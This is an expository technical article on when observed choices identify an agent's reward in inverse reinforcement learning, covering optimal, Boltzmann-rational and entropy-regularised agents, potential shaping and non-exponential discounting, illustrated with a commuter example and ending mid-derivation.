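# Identifying rewards from observed choices: entropy-regularised and non-exponentially discounting agents

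## Rewards, decision models and what observed behaviour can identify

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what an agent wants from a record of what it does. The agent can be a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. What it wants is represented by a reward function, which gives a numerical score to each step the agent takes. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a given reward function and looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible.

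Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem of identifying rewards from observed behaviour to control theory, where Kalman asked in 1964 whether an observer of optimal policies could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost function. Economists in the 1970s similarly tried to derive utility functions from observed choices. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, brought the problem into machine learning.

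Many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. Someone who takes the bus to work might hate cycling or might like the bus. The observer's assumptions about how preferences lead to choices determine which explanations remain possible.

### A commute as a decision process

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state given the current state and action. A reward function $R(s,a,s')$ assigns a number to taking action $a$ in state $s$ and reaching $s'$.

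For example, a commuter can be in one of three states: home, the bus stop or work. From home they can cycle straight to work or walk to the bus stop, where they can take the bus or a taxi to work. The episode ends when they reach work, and every action is deterministic. The rewards are −6 for cycling, −1 for walking to the stop, −4 for the bus and −8 for the taxi. They are all negative because every leg of the trip is a nuisance or an expense.

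The return of a path is its total reward, with later rewards counting for less. Under exponential discounting with factor $\gamma$, a path with rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$ has return

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, walking and then taking the bus has return −1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −4.6. Walking and then taking a taxi has return −8.2, and cycling has return −6.

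A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ for an agent that follows $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking $a$ in $s$ and then following $\pi$. An optimal policy has the highest value attainable in every state, and $V^\star$ and $Q^\star$ denote its values. For the commuter, $Q^\star$(home, walk) is −4.6 and $Q^\star$(home, cycle) is −6, so the optimal policy is to walk to the stop and take the bus.

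### Decision models

A decision model links the commuter's rewards to what the commuter does. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, call it a "behavioural model" and define it as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. They include the environment's transition probabilities in the model because the same rewards can lead to different behaviour in different environments.

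Perfect optimality is the simplest decision model. A common alternative is the Boltzmann-rational agent, which picks each action with probability proportional to $\exp(Q^\star(s,a)/\lambda)$. The temperature $\lambda$ sets how noisy the choices are. When $\lambda$ is near zero, the agent almost always takes the best action, and when it is high, the agent chooses almost at random. An entropy-regularised agent, which values randomness in its own choices as well as reward, follows a closely related rule.

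Inferring a reward from choices means inverting a model of how the agent decides, so the inference can only be as good as the model. Suppose the commuter, once at the stop, takes the bus nine mornings in ten and a taxi on the other. An optimal agent mixes two actions only if they are equally good, so an observer who assumes optimality must conclude that the commuter is indifferent between bus and taxi. From the same record, an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the bus is worth $\lambda \ln 9$, or about $2.2\lambda$, more than the taxi.

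### What it means to identify a reward

Even with the right decision model, running it backwards usually gives a whole set of rewards. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe such sets by the transformations that connect their members. Let $f$ be a decision model and $T$ a set of transformations, each of which turns one reward function into another. Then $f$ determines $R$ up to $T$ when

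$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \iff R_2 = t(R_1) \text{ for some } t \in T.$$

The condition requires that no transformation in $T$ changes the behaviour (right to left) and that any two rewards that produce the same behaviour differ by a member of $T$ (left to right). If $T$ contained only the identity transformation, behaviour would identify the reward exactly.

The definition compares whole policies rather than samples of behaviour, which amounts to giving the observer unlimited data. Cao and colleagues explain why this idealisation is fair. If the agent visits every state repeatedly, the share of visits on which it takes a given action converges to the true probability of that action. If it also keeps trying every action, counting next states recovers the transition probabilities in the same way. More data therefore lets the observer estimate the policy more accurately, but it does not help with inferring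 the reward from the policy.

A better algorithm does not help either. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ produce the same policy, any algorithm whose only input is the policy returns the same answer for both, so it is wrong for at least one of them. A Bayesian method can favour $R_1$ only if its prior already did, because the two rewards make every observation equally likely and more data never changes the odds between them.

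### How little an optimal agent reveals

Perfectly optimal behaviour is about the worst case for identifying a reward. If the reward is the same constant $c$ at every step and the process never ends, every policy earns $c + \gamma c + \gamma^2 c + \dots = c/(1-\gamma)$, so every policy is optimal, including the one observed. Cao and colleagues use this example to show why the problem is ill-posed, a point they credit to Russell. If episodes can differ in length, the constant must be zero for every policy to be optimal. At −1 per step, for example, cycling would beat the bus because it takes one step instead of two.

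They also offer another degenerate answer, which is to give any positive reward to the action the agent was seen to take and zero to all the others. This works if the amount is the same in every state. If it varies, the agent may do better by giving up a small reward now to reach a state with a large one, and then the reward no longer explains the observed behaviour.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the full set of rewards that make a given policy optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, a 2018 introduction to the subject, reproduces their condition for rewards that depend only on the state. Write the rewards as a vector $R$ and the transition probabilities under the observed policy as a matrix $P_\pi$. The values satisfy $V = R + \gamma P_\pi V$, which solves to $V = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$. The policy is optimal exactly when,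 for every alternative action $a$ with transition matrix $P_a$,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

in every component. The expression on the left is the expected value of the next state under the observed action minus the same quantity under the alternative. Only its sign matters. A gap of 0.01 and a gap of 10,000 satisfy the condition equally well, and $R = 0$ satisfies it for every policy. The solutions also form a cone: double any solution, or add two together, and the result is another solution.

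For the commuter who always walks and takes the bus, optimality gives two inequalities on four unknown rewards. The bus reward must be at least the taxi reward, and the walking reward plus 0.9 times the bus reward must be at least the cycling reward. The commuter's choices are therefore consistent with a taxi reward of either −4.01 or −4,000.

Skalse and colleagues describe exactly which rewards produce the same behaviour, assuming that the agent takes every optimal action with positive probability, so that ties are visible. Their description also shows how to construct these rewards. We can choose any number $\Psi(s)$ for each state, with zero for terminal states. We then set the reward of each optimal action so that its expected reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected $\Psi$ of the next state equals $\Psi(s)$, and give every other action any reward that leaves its total below $\Psi(s)$.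 For example, choosing 50 for home and −10 for the bus stop gives the bus a reward of −10 and the walk a reward of 59. With any taxi reward below −10 and any cycling reward below 50, this commuter behaves exactly like the original one.

All this assumes that the observer knows the agent's whole policy. An observer who sees only the paths an optimal agent takes has less information, because the agent may never enter some states. For example, a commuter who always cycles never shows what they would do at the bus stop.

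Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and added criteria for choosing among the solutions. They preferred rewards that make the observed action much better than the next best one, and rewards that are small and mostly zero. These criteria produce a single answer, which can be found by linear programming. But they are preferences about what a reward function should look like, and the commuter's behaviour gives no evidence that the commuter's own reward function fits them.

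### Potential shaping

One family of alternatives matters more than the rest because it survives any change of environment. Choose a function $\Phi$, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward with

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

This is potential shaping, which engineers use to speed up learning. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains that when real rewards are rare, a well-chosen potential indicates at every step whether the learner is getting closer to one. Engineers want a guarantee that the extra term will not change which behaviour is best, but the same guarantee means that someone trying to infer the reward cannot tell from the best behaviour whether the term is there.

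The proof is a sum along a path. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare it to a conservative force in physics, where the work done depends only on the end points. Over a path through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the added terms contribute

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)] + \dots$$

The term $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ in the first bracket cancels against $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ in the second. The potentials of the other intermediate states cancel in the same way, leaving $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. If the path is infinite and $\Phi$ is bounded, the $\gamma^T$ term goes to zero. If the path ends in a terminal state with potential zero, the term is zero. In both cases the return changes by $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state, and the agent does not control that. Every policy's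 expected return from a given start therefore changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies is unchanged.

Here is the commuter's reward again, shaped with a potential of 2 at home, 10 at the bus stop and 0 at work:

| Action | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle to work | −6 | −8 |
| Walk to the stop | −1 | 6 |
| Take the bus | −4 | −14 |
| Take a taxi | −8 | −18 |

Someone reading the right-hand column would think this person loves the walk and dreads the bus. The returns are −8 for cycling, −6.6 for walking and taking the bus, and −10.2 for walking and taking a taxi, each 2 lower than before.

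It matters that the potential at work is zero. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, but no step follows the last one in an episode to subtract what it added. If work instead has a potential of 20 and the others zero, cycling gains 0.9 × 20 = 18, while the slower bus route gains only 0.81 × 20 = 16.2. Cycling then comes out ahead, 12 to 11.6.

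Shaping lowers $Q^\star(s,a)$ by $\Phi(s)$ for every action in state $s$, so the differences between actions' values do not change. A Boltzmann-rational agent's choice probabilities depend only on those differences, so its behaviour does not change either.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that potential shaping preserves optimal policies and that, apart from positive rescaling, no other transformation is guaranteed to do so without further assumptions about the environment. Jenner and colleagues showed that potential shaping remains the only addition with this guarantee even if the designer knows that certain transitions are impossible, provided the agent could in principle control which of the remaining ones occur. Both results concern rewards that must work across many environments. In a single known environment, many more transformations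 preserve optimal behaviour, as the recipe with $\Psi$ showed.

### Discount functions

The cancellation in that sum depends on exponential discounting. If we replace $\gamma^t$ with a general discount function $d(t)$, the weight on reward $t$ steps ahead, with $d(0) = 1$, then the potential of the state reached at step $t$ enters the return with coefficient $\gamma d(t-1) - d(t)$. This coefficient is zero at every step only if each weight is $\gamma$ times the previous one, which means $d(t) = \gamma^t$. For an agent that discounts in any other way, the potentials along the route do not all cancel, so ordinary potential shaping can change what the agent does.

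This matters for people because, as Skalse and Abate note, much behavioural research finds that hyperbolic discounting fits human choices better than exponential discounting. The hyperbolic discount function is $d(t) = 1/(1+kt)$ with $k > 0$. Economists often use a simpler alternative, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which gives weight 1 to the present and $b\delta^t$ to each later step $t$, where $b < 1$ is the present-bias factor and $\delta$ is the long-run discount factor.

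| Discount function | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 5 | t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.590 | 0.349 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.091 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, b = 0.7, δ = 0.95 | 1 | 0.665 | 0.632 | 0.542 | 0.419 |

These functions differ in the share of the remaining weight that each step of delay removes. In the exponential row, every step removes a tenth. In the hyperbolic row, the first step removes half and the tenth step only about 9 per cent. In the quasi-hyperbolic row, the first step removes about a third and each later step 5 per cent. An agent of either non-exponential kind can therefore prefer the larger, later of two rewards while both are far off, then switch to the smaller one when it is near.

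Hyperbolic discounting can also produce infinite values. With $k = 1$ the discount weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their sum grows without limit, so receiving one unit of reward per step forever would have infinite value. Skalse and Abate avoid this by working mostly with episodic environments, in which every policy reaches a terminal state within a fixed number of steps.

### Imitation and preferences

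Whether this ambiguity does harm depends on what the learned reward is for. Suppose the data come from a decision model $f$ and the user wants to compute another quantity $g$ from the reward. Skalse and colleagues consider the ambiguity harmless if any two rewards that give the same $f$ also give the same $g$.

If the aim is imitation, meaning a machine that makes the same trip under the same conditions, any reward that reproduces the behaviour will do, including the one with a potential of 10 at the bus stop. Skalse and Abate contrast this with preference elicitation, which aims to find out what a person wants and therefore needs a reward that matches those wants as closely as possible.

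The difference between the two aims matters when conditions change. Cao and colleagues connect this to the Lucas critique in economics, the argument that a pattern fitted to people's past behaviour can fail once a new policy changes the circumstances they were responding to. According to The Gradient, Ng and Russell called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". These properties make a reward worth learning, but only the right reward transfers. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) starts from the problem that rewards that explain the same demonstrations can lead to different policies in a new environment.

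If the buses go on strike, the commuter cycles under the original rewards, because cycling yields −6, compared with −8.2 for walking and taking a taxi. A second reward function has the same values for walking and the bus, but −4.5 for the taxi and −20 for cycling. It explains an optimal commuter's usual routine just as well, but predicts that the commuter will take a taxi during the strike. The shaped reward in the earlier table still predicts cycling, because potential shaping preserves the ranking of policies in the new environment too, as long as $\gamma$ stays the same.

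Two commuters who behave identically can also start to choose differently when only the reliability of the bus changes. Suppose the bus is late one day in ten, and the first commuter's reward for the ride is −3 when it is on time and −13 when it is late. The average is −4, and only the average affects the choice, so a second commuter whose reward is always −4 behaves identically. If the bus starts running late half the time, the first commuter's average drops to −8 and they switch to the bicycle, while the second keeps taking the bus.

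Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Wherever the transition probabilities differ between the old environment and the new one, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can imply any expected reward in the new one. The result depends on letting rewards vary with the next state. An observer who could assume in advance that they don't would avoid this particular problem, but the assumption would be false for this commuter, who values the ride differently when it is late.

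## What the choices of an entropy-regularised agent reveal

A commuter who always takes the best route shows an observer which route is best, but not by how much. If the commuter's choices vary from day to day, an observer with the right model of that variation can infer how much better one route is than another from how often each is chosen. Cao and colleagues worked out exactly which rewards fit a given policy under one such model, the entropy-regularised agent.

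### The soft Bellman equation

Entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices. In state $s$ it is

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log\pi(a|s),$$

with natural logarithms. It is zero if the agent always takes the same action, and $\log n$ if it picks evenly among $n$ actions. An entropy-regularised agent maximises the expected value of

$$(r_0 + \lambda h_0) + \gamma\,(r_1 + \lambda h_1) + \gamma^2\,(r_2 + \lambda h_2) + \dots$$

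Here $h_t$ is the entropy of the agent's choice probabilities in the state it occupies at step $t$, and $r_t$ is the reward $R(s,a)$ for that step's state and action, averaged over next states. In a fixed environment, the reward affects the agent's choices only through this average. Engineers add the entropy term to make a learning program explore. Few people want randomness for its own sake, so in models of people the term is mostly a convenient way to represent noise in their choices.

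Let $V(s)$ be the highest attainable value of this objective from state $s$, and let $Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$. These "soft" values differ from $V^\star$ and $Q^\star$ because they include the entropy of all later choices. In state $s$ the agent looks for the action probabilities $p(a)$ that maximise

$$\sum_a p(a)\big[Q(s,a) - \lambda\log p(a)\big].$$

To solve this, write $Z = \sum_a \exp(Q(s,a)/\lambda)$ and $q(a) = \exp(Q(s,a)/\lambda)/Z$. Then $Q(s,a) = \lambda\log q(a) + \lambda\log Z$, and the expression becomes

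$$\lambda\log Z - \lambda\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

The remaining sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $p$ and $q$, which is never negative and is zero only if $p = q$. So the agent does best by choosing $p = q$, and the value it gets is $\lambda\log Z$. That gives two equations:

$$V(s) = \lambda\log\sum_a \exp\!\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big), \qquad \pi(a|s) = \exp\!\big((Q(s,a)-V(s))/\lambda\big).$$

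The first is the soft Bellman equation. Its right-hand side is a smoothed maximum, which is slightly above the largest $Q(s,a)$ and approaches it as $\lambda$ goes to zero. The second is the softmax rule, which economists call the logit model.

If two actions are each worth −4, the soft value of the state is $-4 + \lambda\log 2$, so the agent gains $\lambda\log 2$ from having a second option even when it is no better than the first.

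### From frequencies to differences in value

An observer who knows $\lambda$ can recover the action values from the softmax probabilities up to an additive constant. That is, two lists of action values, $f$ and $h$, give the same probabilities exactly when $f(a) - h(a)$ is the same number for every action $a$. To prove this, suppose first that $f = h + c$ for some constant $c$. Replacing $h$ with $f$ multiplies every exponential by $e^{c/\lambda}$, which cancels between numerator and denominator. Conversely, if the probabilities agree, so do their ratios. The ratio for actions $a$ and $b$ is $\exp((f(a)-f(b))/\lambda)$ under $f$ and $\exp((h(a)-h(b))/\lambda)$ under $h$. Hence $f(a)-f(b) = h(a)-h(b)$, which rearranges to $f(a)-h(a) = f(b)-h(b)$.

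The policy therefore reveals every difference between action values within a state:

$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,b) = \lambda\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(b|s)}.$$

Noise helps because it makes the frequency of each choice depend on the difference in reward. With $\lambda = 1$ and a bus reward of −4, the commuter would take a taxi on almost half of all mornings if the taxi reward were −4.01, but on fewer than one in fifty if it were −8. An optimal commuter would never take the taxi in either case.

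Skalse and colleagues draw the same contrast for a person who compares whole paths instead of choosing actions. Boltzmann-distributed mistakes reveal cardinal information (how much better one path is than another), while error-free comparisons reveal only the order. They add that this depends on the form of the noise, and that many other kinds don't reveal cardinal information. For example, an agent that takes the best action nine times in ten and otherwise picks at random will choose with the same frequencies however much better the best action is than the others.

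The argument also assumes unlimited data. The less noisy the agent, the more the inference depends on rare choices. At $\lambda = 0.5$, for example, a commuter with a bus reward of −4 and a taxi reward of −8 takes the taxi about once in 3,000 mornings, so an observer would need many years of records to estimate the difference between the two rewards.

Noise also lets an observer see choices in situations the agent would otherwise avoid. An entropy-regularised commuter takes every action with positive probability, so even one who prefers to cycle will sometimes walk to the stop and choose between the bus and the taxi. Skalse and colleagues show that the record of an entropy-regularised agent's paths reveals as much as its full policy, except about transitions that no choice of actions could reach.

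### From differences in value to rewards

The softmax rule leaves one number per state undetermined, the soft value $V(s)$. The main theorem of Cao and colleagues shows that behaviour carries no information about it at all. Take any policy $\pi$ that gives every action positive probability, and any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state. Then

$$R(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]$$

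is the one reward function for which $\pi$ is the entropy-regularised optimal policy and $v$ is the soft value function.

One half of the proof rearranges the softmax rule. If a reward $R$ produces $\pi$, taking logarithms gives $\lambda\log\pi(a|s) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] - V(s)$. Solving for $R$ gives the stated formula with $v = V$, so every reward that produces $\pi$ has this form.

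For the other half, choose any $v$ and define $R$ by the formula. Then $R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')] = \lambda\log\pi(a|s) + v(s)$, and substituting this into the soft Bellman equation gives

$$\lambda\log\sum_a \exp\!\big(\log\pi(a|s) + v(s)/\lambda\big) = v(s) + \lambda\log\sum_a\pi(a|s) = v(s).$$

So $v$ solves the equation. It remains to check that nothing else does. Let $V$ be any solution and put $g = (V-v)/\lambda$. The soft Bellman equation for $V$ becomes

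$$e^{g(s)} = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\exp\!\big(\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[g(s')]\big).$$

Each expectation on the right is an average of values of $g$, so it is at least the minimum, $g_{\min}$. At the state where $g$ is smallest, this gives $g_{\min} \ge \gamma g_{\min}$, so $g_{\min} \ge 0$ because $\gamma < 1$. The same argument at the state where $g$ is largest gives $g_{\max} \le 0$. So $g$ is zero everywhere, $V = v$, and the softmax rule returns $\pi$.

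Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions in each, the reward consists of $|S||A|$ numbers. The action probabilities in a state sum to one, so the policy supplies only $|S|(|A|-1)$ independent numbers. That leaves $|S|$ numbers undetermined, one for each value $v(s)$. In the commuter's case, optimal behaviour gave two inequalities on four unknown rewards. Noisy behaviour turns these into two equations, which leave the soft values of home and the bus stop undetermined. The value of work is fixed at zero because the episode ends there.

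Any two rewards in this set differ by potential shaping. If $v_1$ gives $R_1$ and $v_2$ gives $R_2$, then setting $\Phi = v_1 - v_2$ yields

$$R_2(s,a) = R_1(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s).$$

When rewards depend only on the state and action, potential shaping is the only ambiguity in the reward of an entropy-regularised agent, whereas it was a small part of the ambiguity for an optimal agent in a known environment. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) starts from the same theorem and describes the remaining freedom as raising the reward now and lowering it in the next period, which does not change long-run behaviour.

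Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, points out that Cao and colleagues do not consider rewards that depend on the next state. Allowing such rewards adds one more freedom, which Skalse and colleagues call redistribution. $R(s,a,s')$ can change in any way that keeps its average over next states the same. The rewards of the two commuters in the earlier late-bus example differ in this way.

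The theorem implies that every policy that gives all actions positive probability is optimal for some reward under the entropy-regularised model. A perfect fit in one environment is therefore no evidence that the agent is entropy-regularised.

Cao and colleagues ran a small simulation showing that a recovered reward can reproduce the policy almost exactly and still be wrong. They generated a random environment with 10 states, 5 actions, $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, and computed the optimal policy. They then gave an optimiser the exact policy and transition probabilities, and used it to find a reward and a value function that reproduced the policy. From six random starting points, the fitting error fell close to zero, and the errors in the recovered policy were of the order of one in ten thousand. The recovered rewards were wrong because there were 50 unknown rewards and only 40 independent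 observations, which left the optimiser free to set ten numbers to any value.

Restricting the shape of the reward reduces this freedom but may not remove it. Cao and colleagues give a continuous example, inspired by Kalman's question about quadratic costs. The agent controls a single number whose next value depends linearly on its current value and the action, plus noise. The reward is a quadratic function of state and action, with six coefficients. The agent's actions follow a normal distribution with constant variance and a mean that is linear in the state. The policy is therefore described by three numbers (the variance and the slope and intercept of the mean), which leaves three of the reward's coefficients free.

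### A two-state example

Suppose there are two states, A and B, and two actions. "Stay" keeps the agent where it is, and "go" moves it to the other state. Let $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. The agent stays with probability 0.8 in A and 0.5 in B. The formula gives one reward function for each choice of $v$, and the table shows two of them.

| Value function | Stay in A | Go from A to B | Stay in B | Go from B to A |
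|---|---|---|---|---|
| v(A) = 0, v(B) = 0 | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| v(A) = 0, v(B) = 10 | −0.22 | −10.61 | 0.31 | 9.31 |

In the first row, the rewards are the logarithms of the probabilities. In the second, the reward is −10.61 for entering B and 9.31 for leaving it.

The rewards in both rows produce the same behaviour. Under the second reward, going from A is worth −10.61 + 0.9 × 10 = −1.61, as under the first. In B, staying is worth 0.31 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.31 and going is worth the same, so the agent is indifferent. The round trip from A to B and back has a discounted reward of −2.23 under either row, because the second row's lower reward for leaving A is offset by its higher reward for returning.

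If the agent instead ignores the future ($\gamma = 0$), its choices are a softmax of the immediate rewards. Under the first reward, it still stays in A with probability 0.8 and chooses evenly between its actions in B. Under the second, it leaves A about 3 times in 100,000 and stays in B about once in 8,100. The two rewards are indistinguishable only at the original discount factor, so data from two discount factors can help to separate them.

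An observer who sets the unknown value function to zero gets the reward in the first row. That reward belongs to an agent that behaves the same whether or not it has a future, so this choice is not neutral. Cao and colleagues argue that many methods of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning tacitly make it and so treat the demonstrator as short-sighted. These methods assume that the probability of a path grows exponentially with its total reward. They add in an appendix that, when transitions are deterministic, this assumption is also consistent with an entropy-regularised agent that does look ahead.

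### Boltzmann-rational agents

The Boltzmann-rational agent applies the same softmax rule to $Q^\star$, so it values each action as if all its later choices would be optimal, even though they will be as noisy as the present one. The entropy-regularised agent accounts for the noise in its later choices and includes a bonus for their entropy when it values each action.

With the original rewards and $\lambda = 4$, a Boltzmann-rational commuter compares −4.6 for walking to the stop with −6 for cycling, and walks on 59 per cent of mornings. An entropy-regularised commuter also values having a choice between bus and taxi at the stop for its own sake. This raises the soft value of walking to −3.47, so the commuter walks on 65 per cent of mornings.

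Skalse and colleagues prove that the two models nonetheless leave the same kind of ambiguity. Each determines the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution over next states. For the entropy-regularised agent this follows from the theorem above. For the Boltzmann-rational agent, start from the fact that the most probable action in a state is also the best one. The observer can therefore read off how far each action falls short of the best:

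$$A^\star(s,a) = Q^\star(s,a) - V^\star(s) = \lambda\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\max_b\pi(b|s)}.$$

The optimal value function is again free. Pick any function $w$ of states and set

$$R(s,a) = A^\star(s,a) + w(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[w(s')].$$

Then $R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[w(s')] = w(s) + A^\star(s,a)$. The largest value of $A^\star(s,a)$ in each state is zero, so the maximum of the left-hand side over actions is $w(s)$. So $w$ satisfies the ordinary Bellman equation, whose only solution is the optimal value function. Changing $w$ changes the reward by potential shaping, as before.

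The choice between the models can matter to the observer, because the theorem describes only how the members of each set differ from one another, and the two sets can contain different rewards. In the two-state example, the Boltzmann-rational model with $w = 0$ gives a reward of −1.39 for going from A and zero for everything else. The entropy-regularised model with $v = 0$ has the same gap of 1.39 between the actions in A, but its rewards are lower by 0.22 in A and by 0.69 in B.

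Potential shaping cannot make up that difference. The correction is the same for both actions in a state, so shaping would need a potential $\Phi$ for which $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ is also the same for both. Staying and going lead to different states, so $\Phi(A)$ must equal $\Phi(B)$, which makes the shaping term the same in A and B. The corrections needed are 0.22 in one state and 0.69 in the other, so no reward function belongs to both sets.

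This is because an even split in B produces more entropy than a lopsided one in A. An entropy-regularised agent values entropy, so B attracts it independently of reward. An observer who knows this must assign lower rewards in B to explain why the agent does not go there more often. If an entropy-regularised agent had the Boltzmann-rational reward, it would leave A with probability 0.31 instead of 0.2 and stay in B with probability 0.64 instead of 0.5. Conversely, a Boltzmann-rational agent with the reward in the first row of the table would stay in A with probability 0.86 and leave B with probability 0.60.

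The two readings coincide in a few special cases. If $\gamma = 0$, neither agent takes the future into account. If actions have no effect on the next state, the agent cannot steer towards states with more entropy. And if the most probable action has the same probability in every state, the correction is a constant, which potential shaping can absorb. Outside such cases, the observer has to choose between the models on other grounds, because both fit the policy perfectly.

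### When the temperature is unknown

These results assume that the temperature $\lambda$ is known, as Cao and colleagues do throughout. For a real person, nobody knows it in advance. Multiplying both the reward and the temperature by the same positive number $c$ multiplies the agent's whole objective by $c$, so the best policy stays the same. An unknown temperature therefore adds positive scaling to the list of transformations. It adds nothing else, because replacing $\lambda$ with $c\lambda$ in the formula gives $c$ times the old reward, plus potential shaping. The same is true of the Boltzmann-rational formula.

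In state A of the two-state example, the soft value of stay exceeds that of go by $\lambda\log 4$, which is 1.39 if $\lambda = 1$ and 6.93 if $\lambda = 5$. The observer cannot tell a person with strong preferences who chooses carelessly from one with mild preferences who chooses carefully.

A wrong guess at $\lambda$ does no harm if the aim is to find the best behaviour in the same environment, because scaling the reward does not change which policy is optimal. It does matter when comparing the strength of two people's preferences or adding their rewards together, because each person's reward comes in an unknown unit. If the temperature varies from state to state, as it would for a commuter who chooses more carelessly at the end of a tiring walk, each state has its own unknown factor in front of $\log\pi(a|s)$, and even one person's gaps in different states are no longer comparable.

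### Other forms of regularisation

A modeller could add terms other than entropy to the objective. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied convex penalties in general and found that, for some penalties but not others, the agent's choices determine the reward up to potential shaping.

Their simplest example has one state and two actions, with rewards 0 and 2. With an entropy term and $\lambda = 1$, the agent takes the second action with probability 0.88, and the observer recovers the gap of 2 from the log-ratio. Now replace the entropy term with a penalty of half the sum of the squared probabilities. This also favours mixing, since an even split has the smallest sum of squares. If the agent takes the second action with probability $p$, its objective is

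$$2p - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(p^2 + (1-p)^2\big).$$

The slope of this expression is $3 - 2p$, which is positive for all $p$ up to 1, so the agent always takes the second action. It would do the same for any gap of 1 or more, so the observer again learns only an inequality, that the gap is at least 1. For a gap below 1, the agent would mix the two actions, with $p = (1 + \text{gap})/2$, and the observer could recover the gap exactly from $p$.

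The two penalties differ in their slope near zero probability. The derivative of $p\log p$ is $\log p + 1$, which goes to minus infinity as $p$ approaches zero. The marginal gain in entropy from raising an action's probability above zero is therefore unlimited, so the agent never rules an action out, however bad it is. The squared penalty has a finite slope at zero, so a large enough gap in reward reduces an action's probability to exactly zero. Lowering that action's reward further doesn't change the observed choices.

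Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour generalise this. The observer recovers the reward up to potential shaping if the gradient of the penalty becomes unbounded as the agent's behaviour approaches the edge of what is possible. Entropy meets this condition, but it isn't met by the sparse Tsallis entropy, which researchers use when they want poor actions to have a probability of exactly zero.

Relative entropy, which penalises departures from a reference policy $\pi_0$, also meets this condition. If $\pi_0$ gives every action positive probability, the derivation above still works with $\log(\pi(a|s)/\pi_0(a|s))$ in place of $\log\pi(a|s)$. But the observer has to know $\pi_0$. If a commuter takes the bus out of habit and the observer leaves that habit out of $\pi_0$, the inferred reward will include it as a preference for buses.

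Limits on what the agent may do can also undo the result, even with an entropy term. Suppose a rule caps the probability of the second action in the one-state example at 0.75. Without the cap, the agent would choose that action with probability 0.88, so with the cap it chooses it with probability 0.75. An observer unaware of the rule computes a gap of $\log 3$, or about 1.10, when the true gap is 2. An observer who knows the rule can conclude only that the gap is at least 1.10, because any larger gap would produce the same choice probabilities.

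## Extra observations and assumptions that identify the reward

An entropy-regularised agent's policy determines its reward up to the soft value function $v$, which has one free value per state. To recover the reward, an observer has to find $v$ by watching more behaviour or by assuming something about the reward.

### Two agents with the same reward

Suppose two agents have the same reward function and temperature, but different discount factors, different transition probabilities, or both. Let agent $i$ have discount factor $\gamma_i$, policy $\pi_i$ and soft value function $v_i$, and let $\mathbb{E}_i$ be the average over next states in its environment. The formula for the reward holds for both agents, so

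$$\lambda\log\pi_1(a|s) + v_1(s) - \gamma_1\mathbb{E}_1[v_1(s')] = \lambda\log\pi_2(a|s) + v_2(s) - \gamma_2\mathbb{E}_2[v_2(s')].$$

Moving the policies to one side gives

$$\lambda\log\frac{\pi_1(a|s)}{\pi_2(a|s)} = \gamma_1\mathbb{E}_1[v_1(s')] - v_1(s) - \gamma_2\mathbb{E}_2[v_2(s')] + v_2(s).$$

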